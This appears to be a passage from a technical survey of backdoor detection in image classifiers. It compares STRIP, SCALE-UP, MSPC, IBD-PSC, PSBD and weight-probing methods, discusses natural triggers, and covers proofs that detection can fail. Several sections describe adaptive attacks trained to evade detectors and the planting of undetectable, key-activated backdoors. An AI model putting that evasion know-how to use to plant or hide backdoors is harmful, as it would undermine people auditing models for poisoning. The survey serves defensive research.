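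Gao and colleagues' square trigger on MNIST avoided this problem because it sat in a corner that is dark in every digit image. But position isn't the whole explanation, because STRIP also detected every image with their heart-shaped trigger, which was as large as the digit image, at a 1% false alarm rate. Whether a trigger survives depends on what the blending puts on top of it, its contrast, and how strongly the network has learned to respond to it.

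The scores of clean and triggered images overlapped heavily for several kinds of trigger, including photo filters, scattered pixels and patches near the main object. For some traffic-sign networks with triggers over the main part of the image, triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones, so STRIP would treat them as less suspicious. Triggered images also had higher entropy in the three-class example of the margin argument, where the weakened trigger left three classes nearly tied instead of two.

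Kiourti and colleagues' own detector, MISA, goes back to pasting parts of the suspect image into other images. It first calculates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction and checks whether the pattern is unusual. This check alone flags about 70% of clean images, so most of the precision comes from the next step. MISA takes the pixels whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean, pastes them into 100 clean images from other classes and flags the original if more than half switch to its label. If the pixel-level analysis doesn't flag the image, MISA repeats the procedure on the outputs of the network's later layers.

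Those later layers allow MISA to detect triggers that can't be cut out of the picture. With them, it caught 94.0% of images with photo-filter triggers and 98.8% of those with smooth triggers, compared with 0.3% and none using pixels alone. For fixed triggers of all kinds, it detected about 97% of triggered images, but with a false alarm rate of 15.5%. Comparing that result with STRIP's at its 1% setting exaggerates MISA's advantage, although MISA also did better when Kiourti and colleagues compared the two across all cut-offs. MISA is also far slower, taking about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and it needs access to the inside of the network.

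Tests from 2025 confirm that STRIP's performance varies widely, even on simple patches. Using ResNet-18, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on GTSRB for BadNets, and 0.74 and 0.92 for Blend triggers, in *TED++*. Pu and colleagues used ResNet-34 and got detection scores of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB for BadNets. But STRIP scored only 0.74 and 0.71 on their Blend attacks, and between 0.63 and 0.68 on SIG, which adds faint stripes to the image, and ReFool, which adds what looks like a reflection. Their results on Blend, SIG and ReFool are much worse than Gao and colleagues' perfect separation with the Hello Kitty picture, which also covered the whole image.

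The disagreement over BadNets on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain by the type of trigger. Le and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.64 for STRIP, Liu and colleagues 0.79 in their tests of TeCo, Huang and colleagues about 0.98 in their work on masks, and Pu and colleagues 0.99. Failed attacks can't explain the lowest figure, because Le and colleagues' trigger worked on every image they tested. The tests differed in network design and training, and either could change how much of its margin a trigger keeps under blending, even if the attack succeeds just as often.

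## Detecting triggers by scaling pixels or disturbing the network

STRIP may miss a trigger if blending covers it with part of another picture. Multiplying an image's pixel values avoids this because it adds no second picture, and disturbing the network leaves the image unchanged. Detectors that use either approach also look for predictions that are unusually hard to change. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC check individual incoming images, MSPC and PSBD check the images in a training set, and several methods from 2026 check a whole model without using any real images.

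### Multiplying the pixels

SCALE-UP works on a deployed model and needs only its predicted labels. It builds on the finding by Li, Zhai and colleagues that a trigger still works when someone brightens its grey pixels. A tester who doesn't know where the trigger is can't brighten it alone, so Guo and colleagues brighten the whole image. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cut anything above full brightness back to 1, and calculate

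SPC(x) = (number of multipliers that leave the label of x unchanged) / (number of multipliers)

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of multipliers at which the network keeps the label it gave the original image. If an image labeled "horse" keeps that label at four of the five multipliers, its SPC is 0.8. SCALE-UP flags an image if its SPC is above a chosen threshold. With five multipliers, the score has only six possible values, so many images tie, and no threshold can separate a clean image from a triggered one if both keep their labels at every multiplier.

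Guo and colleagues first checked the effect on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and ISSBA triggers. In a network without a backdoor, brightening images lowered confidence in the original label, whether or not they contained the trigger. In the backdoored networks, confidence fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. This comparison is better evidence for the method than their kernel theorem, which requires about as many poisoned samples as clean ones.

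They then tested six attacks, all with success rates of at least 98%. SCALE-UP's average AUROC was 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its lowest scores, 0.816 and 0.763, were for a clean-label attack whose trigger is a specially computed noise pattern. Checking an image took only about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction, because the network can process the brightened copies together.

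A second version uses 100 clean images per class to correct for some classes being naturally more stable than others. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of SPC for each class. For each incoming image, it rescales the image's score and the predicted class's μ/σ to similar sizes, then subtracts the second from the first. The correction raised the averages only to 0.933 and 0.909.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train against it. Guo and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the network to give brightened triggered images their original labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. But small amounts of random noise, which barely affected the ordinary attack, sharply reduced the modified attack's success rate.

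### What happens at full brightness

SCALE-UP's weak point is that it clips pixel values at 1, or full brightness, which can erase a trigger. If the trigger is a white square with pixel values of 1 on a grey background of 0.4, multiplying by 3 raises the background to 1.2, which is clipped to 1, and the square disappears. On a background of 0.05, the square would still stand out at a multiplier of 11, because the background reaches only 0.55. Black pixels stay at 0, so a black-and-white checkerboard keeps its black squares even where everything around it turns white.

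Clean images whose pixels are all 0 or 1 have the opposite problem. Multiplying the pixels and capping them at 1 leaves these images unchanged, so their SPC is 1 whatever the network has learned. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out both problems in *IBD-PSC*. The second would be severe on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and clean digits would hardly change.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, examined individual failures on photographs, using pixel multipliers from 2 to 12. A Blend trigger on a CIFAR-10 image had almost vanished by a multiplier of 7, and the network stopped giving the target label. Clean images with dark main objects often kept their labels because the objects kept their shape. A few clean images turned completely white and still kept their original label, presumably because the network gives that label to a blank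 image. In their tests, the SPC scores of clean and Blend-poisoned samples overlapped so much that they were indistinguishable.

Their alternative, called MSPC, judges training samples rather than incoming images. Before multiplying, it darkens the image slightly and hides most of it:

xᵐ = (x − τ)·m

Here τ is a small constant and m is a mask with values near 1 over the important part of the trigger and near 0 elsewhere. Subtracting τ before multiplying delays the loss of contrast. For example, multiplying pixels of 0.20 and 0.15 by 7 brings both to full brightness, but subtracting 0.1 first gives 0.70 and 0.35. The mask helps with white triggers because it turns the surroundings black, and scaling doesn't change black pixels. It also removes most of the main object from clean images, so their predicted labels should change.

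Each multiplier then contributes +1 if the masked, brightened copy has the same label as the original image, and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average of these values. With 11 multipliers, a sample that keeps its label nine times scores (9 − 2)/11, or 0.64, and one that keeps it four times scores −0.27.

Nobody gives the tester the mask, so MSPC has to find it along with the poisoned samples. It looks for a mask that makes the predictions of the currently suspected samples as stable as possible, then uses that mask to decide again which samples to suspect. If wᵢ is 1 for a suspected sample and 0 for any other, the second step minimises

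Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)·score(xᵢ)

For a fixed mask, this sum is smallest when every sample with a positive score is a suspect. A match counts +1 and a mismatch −1, so MSPC suspects any sample that keeps its label at six or more of the 11 multipliers. This threshold follows from the scoring, so the tester doesn't have to choose one or supply clean images.

Pal and colleagues report average AUROC gains of about 4 to 36% over earlier methods, on attacks that include patches, clean-label poisoning and image warping. The search uses one mask for all the suspected samples, which suits a patch always in the same corner. Why one mask should work for triggers that cover the whole image is less clear, but it may be because networks often rely on only part of such a trigger, as Huang and colleagues found earlier.

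### Amplifying the later layers

Because pixel values have a maximum, Hou and colleagues leave the image unchanged and amplify signals inside the network, whose weights have no such limit. Their method, IBD-PSC, checks one input at a time, as SCALE-UP does, but it requires access to the network's parameters and about 100 clean images with known labels.

The amplification takes place in batch normalisation layers, which most modern image classifiers contain. Such a layer takes a feature value a, standardises it, and applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

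b = γ·(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5. After training, the network uses the μ and σ saved during training rather than recalculating them for each image, so the next normalisation layer doesn't cancel the increase.

IBD-PSC then works as follows:

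1. Amplify the last normalisation layer, then the last two, then the last three, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five altered networks, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Record the label that the original network gives the incoming image.
4. Average the probability that the five altered networks give that label.
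5. Flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

In symbols, with y′ as the original label and Fᵢ as the network whose last i layers have been amplified:

PSC(x) = (1/5) Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)_y′, for i from k to k + 4

If the five networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 to a triggered image's label, the image's score is their average, 0.97, and IBD-PSC flags it. A clean image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 scores 0.30 and passes.

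Hou and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and 200 ImageNet classes. Across the seven attacks in the main comparison, IBD-PSC's average AUROC on these datasets was 0.992, 0.969 and 0.990, respectively. SCALE-UP did worse than in its own paper, mostly because of its results on the Blend and WaNet attacks. The results table lists SCALE-UP's CIFAR-10 average as 0.73, but its seven CIFAR-10 results average 0.87.

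Detection depends heavily on which layers are amplified. When Hou and colleagues amplified every normalisation layer instead of only the later ones, the AUROC fell to 0.66 for Blend and 0.22 for a clean-label attack. In the clean-label attack, predictions for triggered images had become less stable than those for clean ones, so disturbing the network can reverse the signal, as changing the image can.

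Hou and colleagues also trained backdoored networks to keep classifying clean images correctly under amplification, which should make clean images look as stable as triggered ones. IBD-PSC's AUROC stayed at 0.986 or above against BadNets, but fell to 0.819 against WaNet when the attacker used the most extreme weighting. They attribute the method's resistance to step 1, which usually picks different layers from those the attacker trained on.

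### Why very large features should mean the target class

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about amplifying a single layer. Under the theorem, a large enough increase in γ and β makes the layer's features arbitrarily large, and once the features exceed some size M, the network assigns any input to the target class. Triggered images already have that label, so they keep it, while the labels of clean images change.

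The proof models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and assumes that the rest of the network assigns each point to the cloud most likely to have produced it. A small trigger has to move features from anywhere in the other clouds into the target class's region. In the proof, this implies that the target class has the widest cloud. Far from all the centres, the widest cloud is the most likely source of any point, so the network predicts the target class there.

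For example, suppose images have a single feature. An ordinary class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 2. A clean image at 3 belongs to the ordinary class. Multiplying its feature by 1.5 moves it to 4.5, where it is still classified as ordinary, but multiplying by 5 moves it to 15. There it is still closer to the ordinary class's centre, at a distance of 12 rather than 18. But it is 12 standard deviations from that centre and only 9 from the target class's, so it is classified as the target class. The classification switches when the feature reaches about 9.2.

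Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The proof requires the trigger to be a very small change, with a length far below 1, but the nine-pixel MNIST square has a length of 3. Real classifiers also don't usually compare bell curves. Their last layer is linear, so if amplification multiplies all the final features f by s, the logit of class k becomes

s·(wₖ·f) + bₖ

For large s, the constant bₖ becomes negligible, and the network predicts the class with the highest wₖ·f. That class depends on the image, and for a clean image it may well be the correct one. Any general tendency to predict the target class would have to arise in the nonlinear layers before the last one.

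The experiments support the theorem in many cases but not all. Hou and colleagues amplified one normalisation layer at a time and measured the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the network assigned to the target class. Adap-Patch in the table is an attack designed to make the features of poisoned samples hard to distinguish from those of clean samples.

| Attack | First layer × 5 | First layer × 100,000 | 15th layer × 5 | 15th layer × 100,000 |
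|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.8% | 100% | 11.4% | 29.0% |
| WaNet | 10.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| BATT (rotation) | 62.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% | 0.4% | 76.8% | 96.5% |

According to the theorem, all eight figures in the two columns for 100,000 should be close to 100%, but only six are. The other two show that some layers don't push clean images to the target class at any realistic strength, which is one reason IBD-PSC spreads a small increase over several layers.

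The theorem also implies that if amplification moves every input to the target class, clean images from that class keep their label too, so a detector based on stability should flag them. On CIFAR-10, where classes are the same size, it would falsely flag a tenth of all clean images.

Hou and colleagues tested this with four attacks and found that confidence in the original label usually fell below 0.9 for clean target-class images too. The altered networks tended to move these images into classes that are harder to learn, a result the researchers call unexpected and leave for later work. IBD-PSC avoids most of these false alarms because the networks don't follow the theorem. For WaNet, the networks followed it more closely, and IBD-PSC flagged 69% of clean target-class images.

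### Switching off random units

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. A tester can also use it after training to measure how much of the network a prediction needs. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses dropout to find poisoned samples in a training set. The tester trains a network on the suspect data, applies dropout, and looks for samples whose predictions hardly change.

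They first measured uncertainty in the standard way with dropout, running each image through the network several times and taking the standard deviation of the top class's probability. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this worked for BadNets, whose poisoned samples had much less uncertainty than clean ones. It failed for WaNet, whose poisoned samples sometimes had as much uncertainty as clean ones, or more. Their version of WaNet was a hard test because the training set also contained two correctly labelled cover samples for every poisoned one. Brightening the images threefold before applying dropout narrowed the gap further.

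A standard deviation measures how much the dropout runs differ from each other, not how far they are from the original prediction. Suppose a network gives a clean image of a ship a probability of 0.95 for "ship" without dropout, and 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 in three runs with dropout. The three values are close together, so their standard deviation is tiny, even though the probability has fallen from 0.95 to about 0.05.

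Li and colleagues therefore counted how often dropout changed the predicted label, using a range of dropout rates and three runs per image. In the BadNets and WaNet networks, at some dropout rate, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed, while almost none on poisoned samples did. Nearly all the changed predictions on clean images switched to the target class.

Their detector, PSBD, replaces the count of changed labels with the average loss of confidence:

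PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ P_c(x; dropout run i)

Here c is the label predicted without dropout, P_c is its probability and k is the number of runs. PSU stands for prediction shift uncertainty. The ship in the example scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A poisoned sample with a probability of 0.99 without dropout, and 0.97, 0.93 and 0.80 with it, scores 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. PSBD treats low scores as suspicious.

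The tester has to choose a dropout rate without knowing which samples are poisoned. PSBD uses a set of clean images, which don't need labels, 5% the size of the training set. It looks for a rate that changes about 80% of the predictions on these images and makes the gap between that share and the training set's lower share as wide as possible. If 10% of the training samples were poisoned and their predictions never changed, the training set's share would be 72%, a gap of 8 percentage points. With 1% poisoning, the gap would shrink to 0.8 points, which random variation could easily hide. PSBD still caught 98.2% of poisoned samples in a CIFAR-10 test with 1% poisoning.

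PSBD sets its cut-off at the score that a quarter of the clean images fall below. The table gives results averaged over seven attacks, most with 10% poisoning.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% |

The false alarm rates are below 25%, even though a quarter of the clean images score below the cut-off, possibly because the network has trained on the samples under inspection and so starts out with more confidence in them to lose. PSBD still discards a lot of good data. In the CIFAR-10 BadNets test, a false alarm rate of 10.4% on 45,000 clean samples means throwing away about 4,700 of them to remove 5,000 poisoned ones.

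### Neuron bias

Li and colleagues explain these results with what they call neuron bias. They suggest that training biases some paths through the network toward certain classes. Ordinarily, the details of a clean image outweigh this bias. Dropout removes many of those details, so the network predicts the favoured class instead. The path from a trigger to the target class is stronger, so it still works when some of its units are missing.

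To test the idea, they compared the final feature maps for a clean image and its triggered copy in a BadNets network. The maps looked very different without dropout but almost identical with it. They found a similar but weaker effect for WaNet. The two versions of an image therefore become alike inside the network under dropout, as one would expect if both received the same prediction. The comparison doesn't establish that particular paths cause the change, or that poisoning created those paths.

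Networks without a backdoor can also have a favoured class. In a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data, about 60% of the training images whose predicted label changed under dropout moved to the same class. Poisoning seems to change the favoured class and strengthen the bias towards it.

The CIFAR-10 result has another possible explanation. If dropout pushes nearly all images towards the target class, a triggered image, which the network already assigns to that class, would keep its label even if dropout had destroyed the network's response to the trigger. The feature maps fit this explanation as well as they fit neuron bias, because they show that dropout removes most of the difference the trigger makes. If this explanation is right, clean images from the target class should keep their labels too, an awkward consequence that also follows from Hou and colleagues' theorem.

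The results on Tiny ImageNet are more informative because a general pull towards the target class can't explain them. Most clean images whose label changed went to a class other than the target, while poisoned samples still rarely changed at the right dropout rate. The response to the trigger must therefore have survived at least in part. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the harder dataset less well and so was less biased towards particular classes. PSBD works in both cases because it only requires clean predictions to change more than poisoned ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little theory behind it, and they haven't tested it on vision transformers.

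### Probing a model without images

If a backdoored network tends to fall back on the target class, a tester might find that class without any images from the attack. Several methods from 2026 take this approach. They test the model as a whole, so they can't detect whether a particular image carries a trigger.

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the values inside the network. After each layer computes its output φ(z), they replace it with

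φ(z) + σ·ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. They repeat this many times and count the predicted labels. With weak noise, the labels depend on the image. With very strong noise, they depend only on the network.

Ren, Luo and Li prove this for networks with ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero. For a given draw of noise, the final logits split into two parts:

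logits = σ·u + e(x)

The vector u depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image. The part that depends on the image, e(x), can't exceed a fixed size however large σ becomes. Suppose u is (0.2, 0.5) for two classes and e(x) is (4, 0). At σ = 1 the logits are 4.2 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first class. At σ = 20 they are 8 and 10, so it predicts the second. It would also predict the second class for any other image with an e(x) of similar size, once σ was large enough.

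The evidence for which class the network predicts most often comes from experiments, not the proof. In five attacks on three combinations of network and dataset, nearly all the labels predicted under strong noise were the target class, and their entropy was close to zero. Networks without a backdoor spread their predictions over many classes.

Adding noise to the image didn't work as a substitute for adding it inside the network. Strong image noise also made predictions independent of the input and often concentrated them on one class, but in the backdoored CIFAR-100 networks that class wasn't reliably the target. Internal noise had a weaker effect in shallow networks. In vision transformers, predictions only partly concentrated on the target class and spread out again as the noise increased.

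HTell, from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, skips most of the network. It feeds random vectors straight into the head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. For networks whose features are never negative, each number in a vector is a random value between 0 and 1. For most others, HTell uses Gaussian noise. It then calculates one of two statistics for each class i over N vectors:

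mean response = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ

response norm = √(Σₙ pₙᵢ²)

For the same mean probability, the norm is higher for a class that responds strongly to only a few vectors. If one class gets probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 from four vectors and another gets 0.25 from each, both have a mean of 0.25, but their norms are 1 and 0.5. If the highest norm is above a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names the class with that norm as the target.

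In a test on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged nine of the clean models (2.11%). It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with patch triggers, it caught all 48 models with 10% poisoning and 43 of 48 with 1% poisoning.

HTell needs no images, but it does need models already known to be clean or backdoored. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of random vector, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. An auditor with an unfamiliar architecture would first have to build a similar collection.

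If the head is a single linear layer, the average logit of class i over HTell's random vectors is half the sum of its weights, plus its bias, because numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5. With 512 features, raising the average weight by 0.01 raises the average logit by 2.56. HTell therefore largely detects target classes with unusually large weights. An older method, DQ, checks the average weight directly. On a shared set of 1,582 models, DQ detected 57.8% of backdoors with a false alarm rate of 15.5%, while HTell detected 99.0% with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. One likely reason is that HTell's probabilities compare the classes within a model and include the biases, whereas DQ compares a raw average with a fixed cut-off.

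DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues built on their analysis of the last layer, examines that layer's weights and biases without running the network. It combines several measures because a backdoor doesn't always raise the average weight. In a GoogLeNet with a Blend trigger, for example, the target class's median weight was ordinary, but its upper quartile was the highest of any class. DFBScanner detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, in about a millisecond each. It isn't a stability test, since it disturbs neither the image nor the network. Its success suggests that the last layer's parameters already show much of what random probing reveals.

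## Clean images and unpoisoned models that also give stable predictions

Most of the detectors above flag an image when its prediction barely changes under some disturbance. These flags can be wrong, because a backdoored network's predictions can be just as stable on clean images, and some patterns make predictions equally stable in unpoisoned networks.

### False alarms by class

Hou and colleagues counted false alarms on clean images, separately for the target class and the other classes, in CIFAR-10 networks with eight different backdoors. They compared SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, with their own detector, IBD-PSC, which amplifies some of the network's layers. The table gives the share of clean images that each detector flagged.

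| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| Hardened patch | 90.6% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT (rotation) | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA (edited weights) | 65.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
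| Adap-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

SCALE-UP flagged more than half of the clean target-class images in every case. These images matter most because a working backdoor gives triggered images the same label, so a reviewer has to tell the two apart. In the ISSBA network, even if SCALE-UP flagged every triggered image, it would be only 1.06 times as likely to flag a triggered image as a clean target-class image.

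Clean images from the target class can also keep their label when brightened. One likely reason is that brightening pushes predictions towards that class, as dropout does in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

IBD-PSC does much better, partly because it uses probabilities instead of labels. When Hou and colleagues tried a version that checked only whether the label stayed the same, the false alarm rate for non-target classes in the BadNets network rose from 1.9% to 9.8%. But for WaNet, using probabilities instead of labels only lowered the target class's false alarm rate from 81% to 69%. With ten classes of equal size, the overall false alarm rate for WaNet is about 14%, and the target class accounts for nearly half of the false alarms.

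One remedy is to compare each image's score with the scores of clean images in the same predicted class, as the second version of SCALE-UP does. But this can't separate a poisoned image from a clean one when both have the same predicted class and the same score. Suppose 5% of clean target-class images keep their label at all five of SCALE-UP's multipliers. Flagging only images that keep their label at all five still gives a 5% false alarm rate for that class, and any stricter threshold flags nothing.

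Hou and colleagues also ran a control on a network without a backdoor. As they amplified more layers, its confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean images and for images carrying a trigger, so the trigger patterns don't stabilise predictions by themselves. But an attacker had chosen those patterns for a different network, and this one had not been trained to respond to them. A pattern chosen to suit an unpoisoned network can have quite a different effect.

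### Patterns designed after training

Neural Cleanse is a widely used method for checking models for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. It relies on a backdoored network needing an unusually small pattern for its target class. But the search always produces a candidate, even when there is no trigger.

Grosse and colleagues generated candidate triggers for every class, on both clean and backdoored networks, and added them to clean images. They then calculated W, the entropy of the labels the network gives to noisy copies of an image, and applied the same variance test that had separated active triggers from inactive ones. The test flagged every candidate with the same very low p-value, including those from clean networks. When Grosse and colleagues added the candidates to images that they hadn't used to create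 them, the networks assigned all the images to the intended class. A network can therefore respond about as stably to a pattern that was absent from its training data as to a planted trigger.

Grosse and colleagues got different results with universal adversarial perturbations. These are fixed patterns, also designed after training, that make a network misclassify most images. On CIFAR-10 the test had an AUROC of 0.05, far below the 0.5 of guessing, because W varied more among perturbed images than among clean ones, whereas it varies less with working triggers. The perturbed images may not all have been less stable than clean ones, since a mixture of very stable and very unstable images would also have a large spread. On Fashion-MNIST the AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. They call these results inconclusive and point out that a universal perturbation doesn't have to send every image to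 the same class.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two into VGG19, an ordinary ImageNet network. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and the logits for each part. A high correlation means that the network responds to the sum much as it responds to that part alone.

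To check this measure, they added together 1,000 pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlations identified that photograph in 96% of these cases. They then added a photograph to a universal perturbation designed to make the network classify images as sea lions. The logits for the sum followed those of the perturbation, and their correlation with the photograph's logits was close to zero. A perturbation with no particular target class also had more influence than the photograph, but the difference was smaller. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had little effect, leaving a correlation of 0.91 with the original photograph.

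Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network recognises the targeted perturbation and treats the photograph as noise. Papers on backdoors describe triggers in nearly the same way, but nobody had poisoned this network. The result also fits the difference that Grosse and colleagues found between Neural Cleanse patterns, which have a single target class, and the universal perturbations they used, which didn't. When a perturbation was designed for a single photograph, however, the photograph's features still dominated the logits, even though the label changed.

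An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker can print and place in front of a camera. Like a backdoor trigger, it works on many images, but the attacker can design it for a network without a backdoor. *SentiNet* is designed to detect these patches too. Its pasting test works on them because a good patch changes as many labels as a planted trigger does. SentiNet caught an average of 96.22% of attacks across poisoned networks, networks with directly altered weights and untouched networks, and its false alarm rate was 4.64%.

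An alarm over an adversarial patch is a success if the goal is to keep manipulated images away from a face recognition system, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as proof that somebody poisoned the training data.

A poisoned model can also be mistaken for a clean one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studies alternative triggers, which are patterns absent from training that activate the same backdoor. Recovering a pattern unlike anything in the training images therefore doesn't rule out poisoning.

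### Triggers in ordinary models

Unpoisoned networks that respond to such patterns are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers. They used optimisers to search each model for fixed changes to the input that would switch its predictions to a chosen class. They accepted a change only if it was no larger than the trigger in a comparable backdoor attack. They found 315 of these natural triggers, at least one in every model.

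In an unpoisoned VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. An earlier attack on ImageNet planted a trigger that covered 4.6% of the image. Across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, natural patches, which work without poisoning, succeeded on an average of 88% of images, while warps like WaNet's succeeded on only 32%.

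Tao and colleagues think that most natural triggers come from the training data. They designed patterns to work on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tested them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns still worked on more than 70% of images. Networks trained on the same photographs apparently learn many of the same superficial cues.

These triggers don't always produce stable predictions. Tao and colleagues ran STRIP on 20 ImageNet networks, with the cut-off set for 1% false alarms. STRIP's miss rate was below 20% on only three networks for patterns that worked on images of every class and changed a limited number of pixels, on only one network for similar patterns that worked on one original class, and on none for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. They suggest that natural triggers consist of ordinary features, which blending mixes up with those of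 the second image.

The margin argument may also explain this. The optimiser searches for a small pattern that works, so the result is unlikely to be much stronger than necessary. Such a pattern could survive weak noise, as in Grosse and colleagues' test, but fail when blending halves its strength. A planted trigger usually has a larger margin.

Some triggers may also get into a dataset by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images by comparing them with class descriptions. In CC3M, a large set of captioned web images, they noticed 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the data, all with the same caption. They searched two CLIP models for a pattern that would make an image match this caption and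 found one in each. When added to ImageNet test images, the patterns made them match the caption 92.38% and 98.92% of the time.

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that the repeated picture had created an unintentional backdoor. The evidence does not confirm that, because Tao and colleagues found patterns with similar success rates in ordinary classifiers for randomly chosen classes. Searching for patterns that match captions appearing only once would show whether the birthday cake is unusual.

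A network can also learn a natural cue during training the same way it learns a planted trigger. If a photo agency's watermark appears on hundreds of horse pictures and hardly any others, it looks the same every time and predicts the label, so training strengthens the network's response to it for the same reasons as with an attacker's square. If that response becomes strong enough, the network labels a watermarked picture of a car "horse", and blending in another picture may not change the label. A background that nearly always appears with one class can have a similar effect, though it varies more from image to image.

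### Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They trained a network on ImageNet after pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". They also made a network trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to images of other things. Earlier research had found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

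A training set might contain many cats wearing hats, either because their owners dressed them up or because an attacker carefully edited the hats into the photos. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, training can produce the same networks from them. A detector that sees only the data and the network must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however accurately it measures prediction stability.

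In practice, attackers often leave traces, such as the same checkerboard in 600 images, which would not happen in ordinary photography. Recognising the checkerboard as artificial requires knowing what photographs normally look like, and Khaddaj and colleagues consider this kind of assumption unavoidable.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a more formal limit. They imagine a fair coin deciding whether a model's training data is clean or poisoned, and define a detector's error as

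error = ½ · P(alarm | clean data) + ½ · P(no alarm | poisoned data)

If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee that this error stays below ½, the error of guessing, for every combination of clean and poisoned data that differ by at least a set amount. This holds even when the detector sees the entire training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed.

For finite data, the theorem gives a minimum training set size. Reaching an error of 10% on images in CIFAR-10's format would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. To see how such large numbers can arise, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible ones, and the attacker draws only from a secret, random thousandth of them. Each poisoned example looks like a clean one. The only clue is that examples start repeating sooner, and repeats become likely only once the number of examples is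 close to the square root of the size of the secret set.

Real photographs don't look like random grids of pixels, and drawing examples this way wouldn't plant a useful trigger. This still counts as an attack under the theorem, which requires only that the poisoned data differ from the clean data. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular situations. They also give a small example of an attack that does change a classifier's decisions. The attacker knows which statistic the detector checks and shifts half of 150 data points without changing that statistic, and the detector finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

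*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how an attacker who controls training can make a backdoored model look exactly like a normally trained one. Anyone with a secret key can then make the model misclassify an input by changing the input slightly. Natural triggers need no key, so anyone who searches the model can find and use them.

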